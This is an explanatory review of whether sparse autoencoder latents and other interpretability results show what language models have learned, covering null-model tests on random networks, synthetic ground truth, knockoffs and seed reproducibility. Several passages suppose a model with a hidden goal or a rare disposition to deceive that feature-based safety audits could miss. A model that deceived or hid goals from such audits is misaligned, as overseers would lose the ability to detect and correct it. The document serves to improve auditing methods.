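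Dennett allows that the same data can contain several patterns. Critics argue that his standard admits far too many, because there are endless ways to divide data into pattern and noise. *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems* (2026) adds the condition that a regularity must persist in new data from the same system, which excludes accidents of one sample. *Really Real Patterns* (2022) proposes a different standard, based on how hard it is to interpret a system as having the pattern. If the pattern is really there, a short program can do the interpreting. This standard is a useful check on probes, because a probe that has to be a large network may itself be doing much of the computation that researchers credit to the network under study.

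Good compression also doesn't show that the network uses the pattern an SAE has found, since the pattern may come from the text. *Do Machine Learning Models Predict?* (2026) describes training as a search for real patterns in the data. But a network computes its activations from its input, so patterns in the text will show up in the activations whether or not the network has learned to use them.

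### Independent methods and interventions

William Wimsatt argued in 1981 that we should believe in things we can detect in several independent ways. Suppose each of three methods produces a certain false result one time in ten. If their errors are independent, all three will produce it one time in a thousand. If the same fault causes the error in each method, all three will produce it one time in ten, and the second and third methods add no evidence. Wimsatt knew that such dependence is easy to overlook.

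Ian Hacking gave a good example of real independence. Blood platelets show small dark spots under an electron microscope. Biologists can put the platelets on a fine grid with labeled squares and look at them again under a fluorescence microscope, which relies on different physics. If the spots appear in the same squares, it would be an absurd coincidence for them to be artifacts of both instruments.

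Hacking's better-known argument, in *Representing and Intervening* (1983), is about intervention. Physicists looking for quarks sprayed a tiny metal ball with electrons or positrons to change its electric charge. Hacking thought this showed that electrons and positrons were real, since the physicists were using them as tools to study something else, but it did not show that quarks were. Interpretability researchers can manipulate a direction in a similar way, and reliable effects are good evidence that the direction affects what the network does. They are weaker evidence that its label is correct, just as the effects of bleeding were weak evidence for the humors.

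Buckner explains why successful prediction can't replace these tests. Besides signal and noise, results can contain artifacts, which carry information without being part of the thing studied. A lens flare in a photograph shows fairly well where the light came from, but there is no flare in the scene. Buckner used to cycle through a forest where sunlight flickering through the trees reliably set off a migraine aura, a jagged shape in the field of vision. The aura was a perfect sign of being in that forest on a sunny day, but medicine could have removed it without changing the trees.

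Buckner recommends comparing many methods, but warns that researchers who don't know which settings cause which artifacts don't know what to vary. This warning applies to SAEs, because researchers could train a hundred of them with different sizes and seeds without changing the setting that causes an artifact.

### What researchers take features to be

Researchers disagree about features partly because they use the word for different things. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) notes that "feature" can refer to a neuron, a direction, an element of an SAE's dictionary or part of a circuit (a set of connected pieces of a network that together produce some behaviour). It attributes the ambiguity to a real disagreement about the right level of analysis.

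Realism is the most confident position. In *Zoom In* (2020), Chris Olah and colleagues proposed that features are the fundamental units of neural networks, that people can study and understand them rigorously, and that similar features form in different networks. They called these claims speculative. *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (2024), a review by Leonard Bereska and Efstratios Gavves, takes up their comparison of features with the cells of an organism and defines features as units that cannot be split into simpler factors. The comparison is a little awkward, because cells have parts. Biologists treat cells as basic because a cell is the smallest thing that can live by itself, and realists need an equivalent reason to treat features as basic.

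Other researchers doubt what they call the strong feature hypothesis, which holds that everything in a network's computation consists of directions, each with one meaning that people can understand by itself. If it were true, a complete catalogue of features would fully describe the network, and developers could check a model for danger by going through the list. These researchers accept that many meaningful directions exist. But a network might also count how many times it has repeated some internal step. That count would matter to the computation without representing anything in the input or output, so studying passages of text would never explain it.

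A network can also behave as if it had a concept that it doesn't represent anywhere. A chess program may choose a move because a deep search favours it, although no single quantity inside the program represents the reason. Similarly, a model might pursue a goal through many small tendencies. Auditors who searched it for a "goal" direction would find nothing, but that wouldn't show that the model had no goal.

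Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, reject the search for a "One True Decomposition". They object to the aim of "carving neural networks at their joints", as Sharkey and colleagues describe it. Biologists study ecosystems, organs, cells and molecules without asking which level is the real one. A larger SAE often splits one latent into several narrower ones. Many researchers see this as a sign that they haven't yet found the true features, but Williams and colleagues think it may only show that there are several levels of detail. They would judge a decomposition by how well it supports causal understanding, prediction and intervention.

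This view is right about levels of detail, but it does not cover every disagreement. *Evaluating Explanations* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) describes two research teams that studied the same kind of task and reached seemingly valid explanations of the same model, but with contradictory mechanisms. Choosing a level of detail does not resolve that contradiction. Usefulness also depends on the network, since an intervention works only if the network responds to it. So the pluralist and the realist mostly disagree about cases in which two decompositions predict the same results under every intervention. Where the predictions differ, as they do for the qualities and the humors in Galen's model, both the pluralist and the realist should accept the experimental result.

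To choose between explanations, Ayonrinde and Jaburi recommend, among other things, those that are hard to vary. They score an explanation E by

hv(E) = log Acc(E) − k(E)

where Acc(E) is the probability that the explanation gives to the observed data and k(E) measures its complexity. An explanation is hard to vary if every small change to it lowers this score. If a researcher saves a "deception" label by adding that an honest text hints at deception, the addition makes the explanation more complex. Unless it also improves the fit enough to pay for itself, the score falls. Alison's theory that pneumonia had changed its type would face the same charge. The formula doesn't escape Goodman's problem altogether, because how complex an explanation is depends on the vocabulary in which people state it.

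*Why AI research needs the philosophy of science*, by elsiejang1, summarizes Lee Sharkey's June 2025 argument that researchers should start from mechanisms instead of features. Researchers had made features the basic unit without agreeing on a definition. Sharkey and colleagues proposed dividing up the network's weights, the numbers fixed by training, instead of its activations. Each component should implement one piece of what the network has learned, such as the fact that the sky is blue, and removing it should make no difference on inputs where that piece isn't needed. A feature is then whatever property of the input triggers a mechanism.

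Some language models represent the days of the week around a circle. Superposition doesn't explain that shape, but a mechanism that counts in cycles of seven would. Parameter decomposition looks for such mechanisms by splitting the network's weights into components. The components must add up to the actual weights, which limits how finely anyone can split them. This method would answer the complaint that SAE training ignores what the network does with an activation, though people would still have to name the mechanisms. Sharkey considered the method immature at the time and not yet practical for large models.

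All these positions leave open whether people can understand what they find. Ayonrinde and Jaburi's Principle of Explanatory Optimism expresses the hope that they can. Its strong form holds that people can understand everything important to the behaviour of a certain class of intelligences, and its weak form holds that they can understand most of it. The class is meant to cover networks that generalise, which have learned structure that also holds for new data. The principle would fail if such networks relied heavily on "alien concepts", which affect what a network does but cannot be explained to people. Ayonrinde and Jaburi think that interpretability can succeed only if at least the weak form is true, but they do not argue that it is true or define the class.

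Researchers have very different hunches about how well human concepts will fit what networks learn. Futrell and Mahowald (2026), in *You Can't Fight in Here! This is BBS!*, quote Geoffrey Hinton's 2018 remark that if there were simple rules for recognizing a pedestrian, people would have solved the problem ages ago. They are more hopeful about language, arguing that linguists have identified many real patterns, in Dennett's sense, and that these have helped to explain both brains and language models. They say anyone who wants to understand how a model handles grammar will have to use the linguists' categories "or else reinvent them". This is a good argument about grammar, which linguists have long studied and which is present throughout the training text. It gives less reason for optimism about whatever a model has learned that people never wrote down.

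*From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability* (2026) is more cautious, because its formal results do not assume that the principle is true. If researchers look for a simpler description of a model and none exists, their failure is a sign that the principle does not hold for that model.

### Tests that could separate the explanations

The table gives the result to expect from each test, depending on where a reported feature comes from.

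| Test | If it comes from the network | If it comes from the data or the tool | If it comes from the investigator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Null model: apply the same method to a network with random weights | The feature is missing or much weaker | Much the same latents appear | Latents from the random network receive equally convincing labels |
| Repetition: train again with a new seed | The feature usually returns | A steady bias also returns, but an accident doesn't | The label returns, perhaps on a different direction |
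| Change of tool: use a method with other assumptions | The same structure appears | An artifact of the tool disappears, but a pattern in the data remains | The same label appears on structures that don't match |
| Intervention: change the activation | The output changes in the specific way predicted, also on new kinds of input | The effect is no larger than that of a random direction | The output may change, but other labels predict the change as well or better |
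| Capacity to surprise: look for results nobody expected | Some categories are unfamiliar and survive further tests | Surprises depend on the settings or the choice of texts | Researchers find familiar categories and explain away the rest |
| Agreement across networks: compare models trained separately | The feature may recur, but a real one can be peculiar to one model | It recurs wherever the data or the tool is the same | Labels match, but structures and effects do not |

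The predictions are tendencies, and some of the tests are much more informative than others. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a feature returns under a new seed 90 percent of the time if it belongs to the network and 80 percent of the time if the tool produces it. Seeing it return multiplies the odds that it belongs to the network by only 90/80, or about 1.1. Suppose also that a random network yields the same latent 5 percent of the time if the feature belongs to the trained network and 80 percent of the time if the tool produces it. Not finding it there multiplies the odds by 95/20, or nearly 5. The factors from two tests can be multiplied together only if the tests don't share a fault.

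A feature can also have more than one source. In Galen's model, the category comes from the books, training builds it into the computation, and a modern reader who knows the four temperaments will spot it sooner than one who doesn't.

### What physicians could not do

The comparison with old medicine is least fair when it comes to experiments. A physician could treat a patient only once, and never learned how the same patient would have done without bleeding. Researchers can copy a network, run the same input through both copies and change a single number in one of them. If the outputs differ, the change caused the difference. Ayonrinde and Jaburi point out that observations of a network are exact and that researchers can repeat experiments on it perfectly. Differences between patients, which made the hospital figures on bleeding so hard to interpret, do not arise when the two patients are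 copies. Alison's defence of bleeding isn't available either, because a stored network is the same this year as last. (A new version of the model may well be different, and researchers then have to test their labels again.)

Researchers can also test an SAE on data with known answers. They choose a set of features, build activations from them and check whether the SAE recovers them. Physicians could not test the theory of humors this way, because they could not create a patient with a known excess of black bile. But the researchers also decide what counts as a feature. If they choose sparse features that lie along fixed directions, the SAE's success shows that it works when its assumptions hold, and those assumptions may not hold for a language model.

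Researchers know the exact value of every number in the network, but they still have to work out which combinations of numbers belong together as units. Ayonrinde and Jaburi compare features to subatomic particles, which physicists had to propose before they could look for them.

A language model's training text contains nearly every category that the people examining the model are likely to think of, which makes it harder to tell whether a category is the network's own. Physicians looking for the four humors did not have this problem, because nothing in a patient's blood came from Galen's books. If researchers look for deception in a model and find a direction in its activations that separates deceptive passages from honest ones, the model may be computing something about deception, or the direction may only reflect the words people use when they write about it.

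## Can the standard tests tell learned features from random ones?

A network with random weights can process the same text as a trained one, but it has learned nothing. This makes it a null model, a case where the structure we are looking for is known to be absent. If a method finds equally convincing features in both networks, those features are not evidence of anything the trained network learned.

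A dead salmon is a famous null model in neuroscience. In *Neural correlates of interspecies perspective taking in the post-mortem Atlantic Salmon* (2009), Bennett, Baird and colleagues put the fish in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations and asked it what the people were feeling. They tested each of 8,064 voxels, the small blocks that make up the scanner's image, for a change in signal during the photographs, using a threshold that noise passes about one time in a thousand. Chance alone should produce about eight "active" voxels. They found 16, including a cluster inside the brain cavity, but none remained after they corrected for the number of tests.

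One such correction limits the *false discovery rate*, the expected share of reported findings that are false. Neuroscientists already had this correction in their software but often didn't use it. Bennett and colleagues reported in the journal version of their study that 193 of 260 relevant papers in *NeuroImage* in 2008 had used a correction, as had 9 of 42 posters at one conference session.

Jonas and Kording (2017), in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, tested neuroscience's methods on a processor, a system that engineers understand completely. They simulated a 1970s chip with 3,510 transistors as it started up three video games, and disabled the transistors one at a time. Disabling any one of 1,565 transistors made no difference, and disabling any one of another 1,560 stopped all three games. Each of the remaining 385 stopped only one or two games when disabled. These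 transistors perform simple operations, such as parts of an addition, that some games happened to need at that moment, but a researcher who didn't know the chip might conclude that one was a "Donkey Kong transistor", specific to that game.

Jonas and Kording also found transistors whose activity varied strongly with the brightness of the last pixel displayed, although none of the five they showed was directly involved in setting it. The chip is full of structure, so it isn't a null model. It is a system with a known ground truth, and the methods found real patterns in it without revealing how it works. Researchers have since tested SAEs both against null models and on systems with a known ground truth.

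### Sparse autoencoders on random networks

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained SAEs on Pythia, a family of open language models, in sizes from 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They used the original and several altered versions of each model. A language model first looks up a list of numbers for each token, called its *embedding*, and the versions differ partly in how they treat these embeddings.

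| Version | Weights of the layers | Embeddings | Label scores, largest model | Variety of tokens per latent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained | learned | learned | well above guessing | grows in later layers |
| Randomised, embeddings kept | random | learned | similar to trained | low |
| Randomised throughout | random | random, but fixed for each token | similar to trained | low |
| Before training | original starting values | original starting values | similar to trained | low |
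| Control | learned | new noise every time a token occurs | close to guessing | high |

In the two randomised versions, the random weights had the same mean and variance as the trained weights they replaced.

To score the labels, Heap and colleagues sampled 100 latents from each SAE and had a large language model describe each one from the passages that activated it most. The same language model then used each description to judge whether the tokens marked in a set of passages had activated the latent. In the 6.9-billion-parameter model, the scores for the trained and random versions overlapped, and the SAEs rebuilt their activations about equally well. In the smallest models, the random versions scored lower. Training the SAEs on ten times as much text, which the researchers tried on two of the models, gave similar results.

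Individual latents show how a random network can score so well. In the largest model before training, one latent responds to the word "trainers", whether the text is about tennis coaches, practice equipment or running shoes. In a randomised version, another responds to "Stark" in Starkville, Stark Raving Solutions and Tony Stark. The labelling model described that latent as responding to nouns for people or entities with authority over something. The idea of authority came from the labeller, since the network had learned no such category and the three passages don't have it in common.

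Heap and colleagues suspected that most latents in random networks were detectors for single words of this sort. They measured how widely a latent's activity was spread over different tokens with the entropy

H = −(p₁ log p₁ + p₂ log p₂ + …)

where each p is the share of the latent's total activation, within its strongest examples, that falls on one particular token. A latent that responds only to "trainers" has an entropy of 0. One that responds equally to eight tokens has an entropy of 3, if the logarithms are to base 2.

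This measure did separate the networks. Entropy rose from layer to layer in the trained network but stayed low in the random ones. High entropy is a sign of meaning only when the label is also accurate, since the control had high entropy and useless labels. In random networks, labels became less accurate as the tokens became more varied. In the trained network, some latents responded to many different tokens and still fitted their descriptions, which is good evidence that training had added categories broader than single words.

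### Why random networks have intelligible latents

The word "trainers" has the same embedding every time it occurs (except in the control), and a random network processes that embedding with the same random weights every time. Some trace of the word can therefore survive through all the layers. Heap and colleagues give a more general argument. Suppose an activation is a sparse sum of directions, x = Dz, where the columns of D are the directions and z holds their strengths. If the next step multiplies x by a table of random weights R, then

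Rx = R(Dz) = (RD)z

The random step changes the directions from D to RD but leaves the sparse strengths z unchanged, so an SAE can look for them after the step as well as before it. Real layers also contain steps that aren't simple multiplications. In small experiments, random networks with such a step seemed to preserve sparsity and sometimes increase it. Heap and colleagues leave open which effect explains the Pythia results.

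The "trainers" latent tracks a real pattern in the text, which the random network passes along, and Heap and colleagues allow that an SAE might be faithfully describing the little that such a network does. But a latent for a single word in a trained network could also come from the text rather than from anything the network learned, and we couldn't tell from a good label score.

Trained and random networks have been easier to tell apart in other experiments. Heap and colleagues cite work by Karvonen and others in which SAEs recovered much more meaningful structure from trained chess models than from random ones. Heap and colleagues suggest that language is unusual because rare words correspond to concepts. In chess, a knight fork (an attack on two pieces at once) depends on where several pieces stand, so a model has to compute it. Bricken and colleagues also found that label scores separated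 their trained one-layer language model from a random one. That model processed ordinary text, so the difference between chess and language can't explain the result. The result does fit the finding that small Pythia models were easier than large ones to tell apart from their random counterparts.

### Hidden features with a known answer

A null model can reveal that a method finds too much, but not whether it finds what is there. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, tested this by building activations from features they had chosen themselves. They drew 3,200 random directions in a space of 100 dimensions and made each activation by adding up about 20 of them, with varying strengths. Then they trained four types of SAE, giving each exactly 3,200 latents and a target of 20 active at a time. They counted a feature as recovered if some latent pointed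 in nearly the same direction, with a cosine similarity above 0.8. (The cosine similarity is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones.)

When all features were equally common, three of the four types accounted for about 67 percent of the variance in the activations but recovered almost none of the features. BatchTopK, one of the most popular types, recovered 3 of the 3,200 features. The fourth type, TopK, recovered 99.9 percent of them.

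TopK keeps a fixed number of the strongest latents on every input and sets the rest to zero. BatchTopK differs only in applying the limit to a whole batch of inputs, so some inputs can use more latents than others. Korznikov and colleagues think TopK succeeded because its stricter rule allows fewer alternative solutions that reconstruct the activations equally well.

Real features probably differ greatly in how common they are, so in a second version of the test some features occurred once in 16 activations and others once in about 300,000. All four types of SAE now explained about 71 percent of the variance. TopK recovered 43 percent of the features and the other three between 7 and 9 percent, almost all of them among the most common. Reconstruction scores depend mostly on common features, so an SAE can score well while missing nearly all the rare ones. That matters for safety audits, because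 a disposition to deceive might rarely be active.

TopK's near-perfect result shows that the equally common features could be recovered, though the other types learned something else. The test may still be too hard, because its features interfere with one another so much. Two random directions in 100 dimensions typically overlap by about 0.1, so 20 active features shift the measured strength of any one of them by roughly √20 × 0.1, or 0.45, when its own strength is around 1. The language model that Korznikov and colleagues studied next has 2,304 dimensions, where 160 active features of similar strength in random directions would cause a shift of only about 0.26. The test's features were also independent of one another, unlike those of a real network. On a separate benchmark with correlated features, TopK again matched the true directions best.

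### Dictionaries with random parts

For a real language model nobody has the list of true features, so Korznikov and colleagues returned to null models. Heap and colleagues had randomised the network, but Korznikov and colleagues kept the network intact and randomised parts of the SAE. They trained SAEs on activations from the middle of Gemma 2, a Google model with 2 billion parameters, and compared them with three handicapped versions:

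- In the *frozen decoder*, the latents' directions are random and never change. Training adjusts only when each latent is active and how strongly.
- In the *softly frozen decoder*, each direction starts at random and may move, but its cosine similarity with its starting point must stay at or above 0.8.
- In the *frozen encoder*, the weights that determine which inputs activate a latent are random. Training adjusts the latent's threshold and its direction.

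In the main comparison, the handicapped versions scored 0.87 for interpretability, and full SAEs scored 0.90. The score measures how accurately a language model, given a latent's label, could tell which texts activated that latent, so guessing would score 0.5. One softly frozen latent had a label about expressions of time for future events and deadlines.

The other headline results were 0.69 against 0.72 for probing and 0.73 against 0.72 for editing. In the probing test, researchers looked for the single latent that best predicted a category, such as a person's profession or the language of a text. In the editing test, they took the activation for a word such as "Paris" and replaced some of its latent values with those for "Tokyo". A successful edit makes the model place Paris in Japan without changing other facts, such as that people in Paris speak French.

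These pairs of numbers come from different handicapped versions, and no single version did well on everything. The full results for BatchTopK, averaged over three seeds, are less striking:

| SAE | Variance explained | Probing | Editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Softly frozen decoder | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

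The editing score is the average of how often the target fact changes and how often the other facts stay the same. An edit that did nothing would score 0 on the first and 1 on the second, for an average of about 0.5. The frozen decoder's 0.55 is therefore only slightly better than doing nothing. The same problem affects the test on a second model, Llama 3, where one frozen SAE explained none of the variance and did no better than guessing at probing. It still scored 0.485 for editing, close to the fully trained SAE's 0.527, so we can't learn much about either SAE from this test.

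The softly frozen decoder did match the full SAE at editing, but its directions are less random than they sound. A cosine similarity of 0.8 allows a direction to turn by 37 degrees. A latent that starts at a random direction r can end at

d = 0.8r + 0.6u

where u is any direction perpendicular to r, and training can choose u to suit the data. The latent could then overlap with a useful direction by about 0.6, when unrelated directions in this model typically overlap by about 0.02. Korznikov and colleagues calculate that a random start has practically no chance of lying within 37 degrees of a given feature. That rules out a close match, but it leaves room for a great deal of learning.

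Further tests by Korznikov and colleagues suggest that the learned part matters. When they tightened the limit to 0.95, which still lets a latent gain an overlap of about 0.3, the editing score fell only slightly, to 0.68. When the latents had the same kind of random start but could not move at all, the score was 0.56. Korznikov and colleagues emphasise how well the tightly limited version did, but the drop without any movement is at least as informative.

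The evidence from the null models is stronger for probing, because the frozen decoder scored 0.69 with directions that never changed. An SAE for this model has 73,728 latents, and Korznikov and colleagues point out that some of them will match almost any category by chance. Still, across two models, three layers and two types of SAE, the full SAEs did significantly better than handicapped versions at probing in 21 of 30 comparisons, at editing in 20 and at reconstruction in all 30.

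TopK, the type that did well on synthetic data, had no special advantage over its handicapped versions on real activations. Korznikov and colleagues infer that its earlier success depended on the simplified data. Alternatively, the real-data tests may be too weak to detect an advantage, since nobody can check TopK's latents against a list of true features.

None of this shows that the latents of ordinary SAEs are unreal. If an exam is so easy that nearly everyone passes, a pass is no evidence that a candidate knows the subject, but many of the candidates may still know it. Korznikov and colleagues say they are criticising how researchers evaluate SAEs, not SAEs themselves. They recommend that anyone who proposes a new type of SAE also train the three handicapped versions and report the gap between it and them on each measure. Some researchers already make similar comparisons. *TRAIL-UKB*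 (2026), which applies an SAE to a network trained on patients' disease histories, includes random directions among its baselines.

### Treating explanations as estimates

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) argues that the problem extends well beyond SAEs. It collects reports that several popular methods, including probes and circuit searches, produce plausible explanations of random networks. It proposes treating an explanation as a statistical estimate, with a margin of error, that has to beat explicit alternatives.

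Its basic test is simple. Researchers apply their method to the trained network and to B random versions of it, and count how many random versions score at least as well as the trained one. Then they calculate

p = (1 + that number) / (B + 1)

With 20 random networks, none of which does as well, p is 1/21, or just under the usual threshold of 0.05.

The paper applies this test to probes, using 100 random networks in each case. Probes for whether a film review was positive did much better than chance at every layer of BERT, an older language model, but the test could not distinguish the trained network from the random ones at any layer. For parts of speech, it could do so only at the middle layers. The other layers may still contain the information, because much of it is already in the embeddings and remains after passing through random layers.

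Probes for the latitude and longitude of named places gave a more encouraging result. The embeddings alone accounted for about 45 percent of the variation in location. After random layers the figure fell to about 38 percent, while the trained layers improved it slightly, and by the final layers the trained model was clearly ahead. It had learned something about geography beyond what its embeddings contained. (A null model can also randomise the categories instead of the network, as the control tasks for probes do.)

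Beating a random network doesn't show which explanation is right. The paper illustrates this with a tiny network that copies its input, 0 or 1, to two internal units, A and B, and outputs 1 if either is 1. Suppose a researcher tests each explanation by switching off the units it leaves out. "A alone", "B alone" and "A and B together" all predict the output perfectly. Preferring the simplest explanation would make matters worse by discarding the only one that includes both units.

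Researchers can settle this by intervening on the network. If the input is 0 and they force A to be 1, the network outputs 1, but "B alone" predicts 0. Forcing B to be 1 rules out "A alone" in the same way. The paper calls a question *identifiable* if the evidence allows only one best answer, and argues that most common interpretability questions are not. When a question isn't identifiable, the paper recommends reporting every explanation that fits the evidence and how much the results change with the seed, the data and the settings. This advice is useful to realists as well as pragmatists, since anyone who hopes to find the network's one true algorithm needs evidence that rules out the alternatives.

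### Controlling false discoveries with knockoffs

An SAE with tens of thousands of latents has the same problem as the salmon study, because if researchers check every latent against some category, many will seem to match by chance. In *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?*, Enkhbayar (2025) uses a statistical method called *knockoffs* to limit the share of reported matches that are false.

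A knockoff is an artificial partner for a latent. A computer generates it so that it has the same correlations with the other latents as the original does, but without using the category labels. Any apparent connection between the knockoff and the category, beyond what the real latents already account for, is therefore luck. Enkhbayar took the 512 most active latents from an SAE on the smallest Pythia model and recorded their strengths on 4,096 film-review sentences, each marked positive or negative. He then trained one classifier to predict the verdict from the latents and their knockoffs together, and compared the weight β that each latent received with the weight β′ of its partner:

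W = |β| − |β′|

If a latent tells the classifier nothing about the verdict that the others don't, it and its knockoff are interchangeable, so W is as likely to be negative as positive. The number of strongly negative values therefore gives an estimate of how many strongly positive ones are luck. To keep the false discovery rate at 10 percent, the method finds the smallest threshold t for which

(1 + number of latents with W ≤ −t) / (number with W ≥ t) ≤ 0.1

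The threshold was 0.158, and 129 latents passed. The formula implies that at most 11 fell below −0.158. If the knockoffs imitate the latents well, we should expect no more than about 13 of the 129 to be false discoveries. But the knockoffs may imitate them poorly, because Enkhbayar generated them from a bell-curve model, while the strength of a sparse latent is often exactly zero.

Enkhbayar concludes that about a quarter of the latents encode relevant information and that the rest are noise or spurious correlations. The claim about the rest doesn't follow, because a latent can fail the test for other reasons. A latent for the Golden Gate Bridge should fail a test about the verdicts of film reviews, however real it is. A latent can also fail because another one carries the same information, or because its effect is too weak to detect in 4,096 sentences.

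Passing the test is also limited evidence, because knockoffs guard against lucky matches with a category but not against patterns that a network merely carries over from the text. In a random network, latents for the words "wonderful" and "awful" could pass easily, because those words predict the verdict. A researcher would therefore need a random network for comparison as well as knockoffs.

### Looking for features in the weights

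All of these tests depend on running text through the network. In *Are the features learned by the model the same as the features…*, the interpretability researcher Stefan Heimersheim proposes one that mostly doesn't. Someone receives five real SAE latents and five made-up ones with similar properties, and has to use the network's weights to tell which are real. They may also use a single prompt, but not the text the SAE was trained on.

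The idea comes from small artificial networks that store features in superposition. Training shapes their weights around the feature directions, so a researcher can find the features by inspecting the weights. If large language models work the same way, their weights should be similarly shaped around their own features, but not around directions that merely summarise the text.

Heimersheim imagines a model trained on text that excludes Wikipedia. If researchers then train an SAE on the model's activations for text that includes Wikipedia, the SAE will probably produce a latent for Wikipedia's style of citation. That latent would help summarize the activations, but training never rewarded the model for dedicating a direction to the citation style.

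In a more worrying example, a model plays strategy games such as Risk, and an SAE produces a latent for "strategic deception". Suppose the model has no such feature, and its deception in these games comes from a broader feature for power dynamics. The latent would detect deception within the games, because the deceptive moves there happen to cluster in one direction. But it could miss deception that the broader feature causes elsewhere.

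Heimersheim poses this as a challenge and does not report that anyone has met it. He cites experiments suggesting that SAE directions affect a network's output in unusual ways, which might mean that the network treats them specially. But he asks whether made-up directions from another way of splitting the activations would have the same effects.

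## Do repeated runs and different tools find the same features?

If a latent corresponds to something in the network, a second SAE trained on the same network should find it again. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, tested this with pairs of SAEs that were trained on the same text in the same order and differed only in their random seed. They trained SAEs with about 131,000 latents on Llama 3 8B, an open model with 8 billion parameters, and only 30 percent of the latents in one SAE had a counterpart in the other.

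### The same recipe with a new seed

Latent number 5,000 in one SAE has no special connection with latent number 5,000 in another, so counterparts can't be matched by number. Paulo and Belrose instead used the Hungarian algorithm, which pairs each latent in one SAE with exactly one in the other so that the average similarity of the pairs is as high as possible. They ran it once on the encoder weights, which determine when a latent is active, and once on the latents' directions. They counted a latent as shared if both runs gave it the same partner, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 in each.

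By this rule, two SAEs trained on the 160-million-parameter version of Pythia, with 32,768 latents each, shared 42 percent of their latents. Chance can't explain that overlap, because the model's activations have 768 dimensions, and a latent's best match among 32,768 random directions would typically have a similarity of only about 0.15. Still, when Paulo and Belrose trained nine SAEs, about 35 percent of the latents in any one of them had no counterpart in the other eight.

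The unshared latents tended to have less accurate labels, but some had very good ones, so a good label doesn't guarantee that a latent will appear in another run. In one seed, a latent responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its label predicted its activity well. The latent paired with it in the other seed responded to characters inside longer words.

In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 SAEs with 16,384 latents each on GPT-2, an older and smaller language model. For each latent, they counted how many of the other 95 SAEs contained one with a similar direction. Many latents recurred in nearly every run, a smaller group recurred in almost none, and few fell in between. The average latent recurred in about 75 percent of runs. That is far more than Paulo and Belrose found, but the dictionaries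 were smaller and their matching rule was looser, since it ignored the encoder weights.

In separate tests, Gerasimov and colleagues found that removing stable latents damaged the reconstruction and GPT-2's predictions much more than removing unstable ones. Removing the unstable latents had little effect, even though the researchers removed four times as many to make up for their being active less often. Labels for unstable latents also more often described spelling. About 39 percent of them mentioned a substring (a fragment of a word), compared with 11 percent for stable latents.

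This makes the low figures less alarming, but averages over ordinary text miss rare features, just as reconstruction scores do. Stability also doesn't prove that the network uses a latent, since the "trainers" latent in a random network would probably appear with every seed too.

Some of the disagreement comes from training SAEs on too little data. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues, 2026) compared SAEs trained on 5, 25 or 50 million activations from Gemma 2 with a reference SAE trained on 500 million. With the BatchTopK design, 2 percent of latents matched the reference by the strict rule after 5 million activations, 17 percent after 25 million and 29 percent after 50 million. Reconstruction was already close to the reference at 5 million, so researchers who watch only reconstruction error could easily stop training while most latents are still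 changing.

Even these figures may overstate the agreement. Ghosh and colleagues print three matched pairs of latents, and in two of them the latent has the same number in both SAEs, which is extremely unlikely unless both runs started from the same seed. Paulo and Belrose learned that every SAE in Gemma Scope, a popular collection from Google DeepMind, also started from the same seed, so agreement among them is weaker evidence than it looks.

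Agreement is highest in very small dictionaries. In *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When*, Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2026) took models that reason in writing before they answer, averaged the activations over each sentence of the reasoning, and trained an SAE with only 15 latents. Across five seeds, an average of 14 of the 15 latents (93 percent) matched. But an SAE that small can only capture the largest differences between sentences, which almost any run will find. Venhoff and colleagues also chose the size partly by asking a language model how clear and distinct the resulting categories were. The match is therefore evidence that a division into 15 is repeatable, but it doesn't show that the model has 15 kinds of reasoning step.

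A penalty on the SAE's weights also raises agreement, perhaps for the same reason. *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization* (Jedryszek and Crook, 2026) added one to SAEs for a small Pythia model, and the share of live latents that matched across three seeds rose from under 2 percent to about 35 percent. But the penalty also killed most of the latents, leaving 1,699 of 16,384 in one setting. At those rates, the number of shared latents would have risen from at most about 330 to about 600, a much smaller gain than the rise in percentage. Jedryszek and Crook suspect that the penalty helped mainly by bringing the dictionary to a suitable size.

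All these counts compare the latents themselves. Li (2026), in *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds*, compared the effects of removing them in two image-processing networks. Li removed one latent's contribution and recorded how the network's output changed, then did the same with the latent's partner from another seed. A pair passed if the difference between the two changes was at most half the size of the first change. In three settings, 12, 41 and 70 percent of pairs passed. When the second SAE had random directions, none of 3,200 pairs passed in any setting.

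Li's results show that similar weights and directions aren't enough to show that two latents match. In the setting with the lowest pass rate, 208 of the 512 pairs with similarities above 0.7 for both failed. Two latents can point the same way and still respond to different parts of an image, or respond with different strengths. But the contrast with random directions is much clearer here than in the label scores, where random networks did about as well as trained ones.

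### Dictionaries of different sizes

A larger dictionary differs from a smaller one by more than its extra entries. In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) asked whether SAEs reveal *canonical* units, meaning a unique and complete set of units that can't be split further. They trained eight SAEs on GPT-2, with between 768 and 98,304 latents, then moved latents from larger SAEs into smaller ones and measured how the reconstruction error changed.

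If a transferred latent lowered the error, it carried information that the smaller SAE lacked. For example, one latent in the 1,536-latent SAE responded to the phrase "make sure", and no latent in the 768-latent SAE resembled it. If a transferred latent raised the error, the smaller SAE already represented the same information, and Leask and colleagues could swap the overlapping latents instead.

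A latent often splits into several as the dictionary grows. Leask and colleagues cite an example from Bricken and colleagues, in which a small SAE had one latent for base64, a way of writing computer files as text. A larger SAE had three: one for letters, one for digits and one for encoded ordinary text. If dictionaries differed only in this way, they could be coarser and finer versions of one classification.

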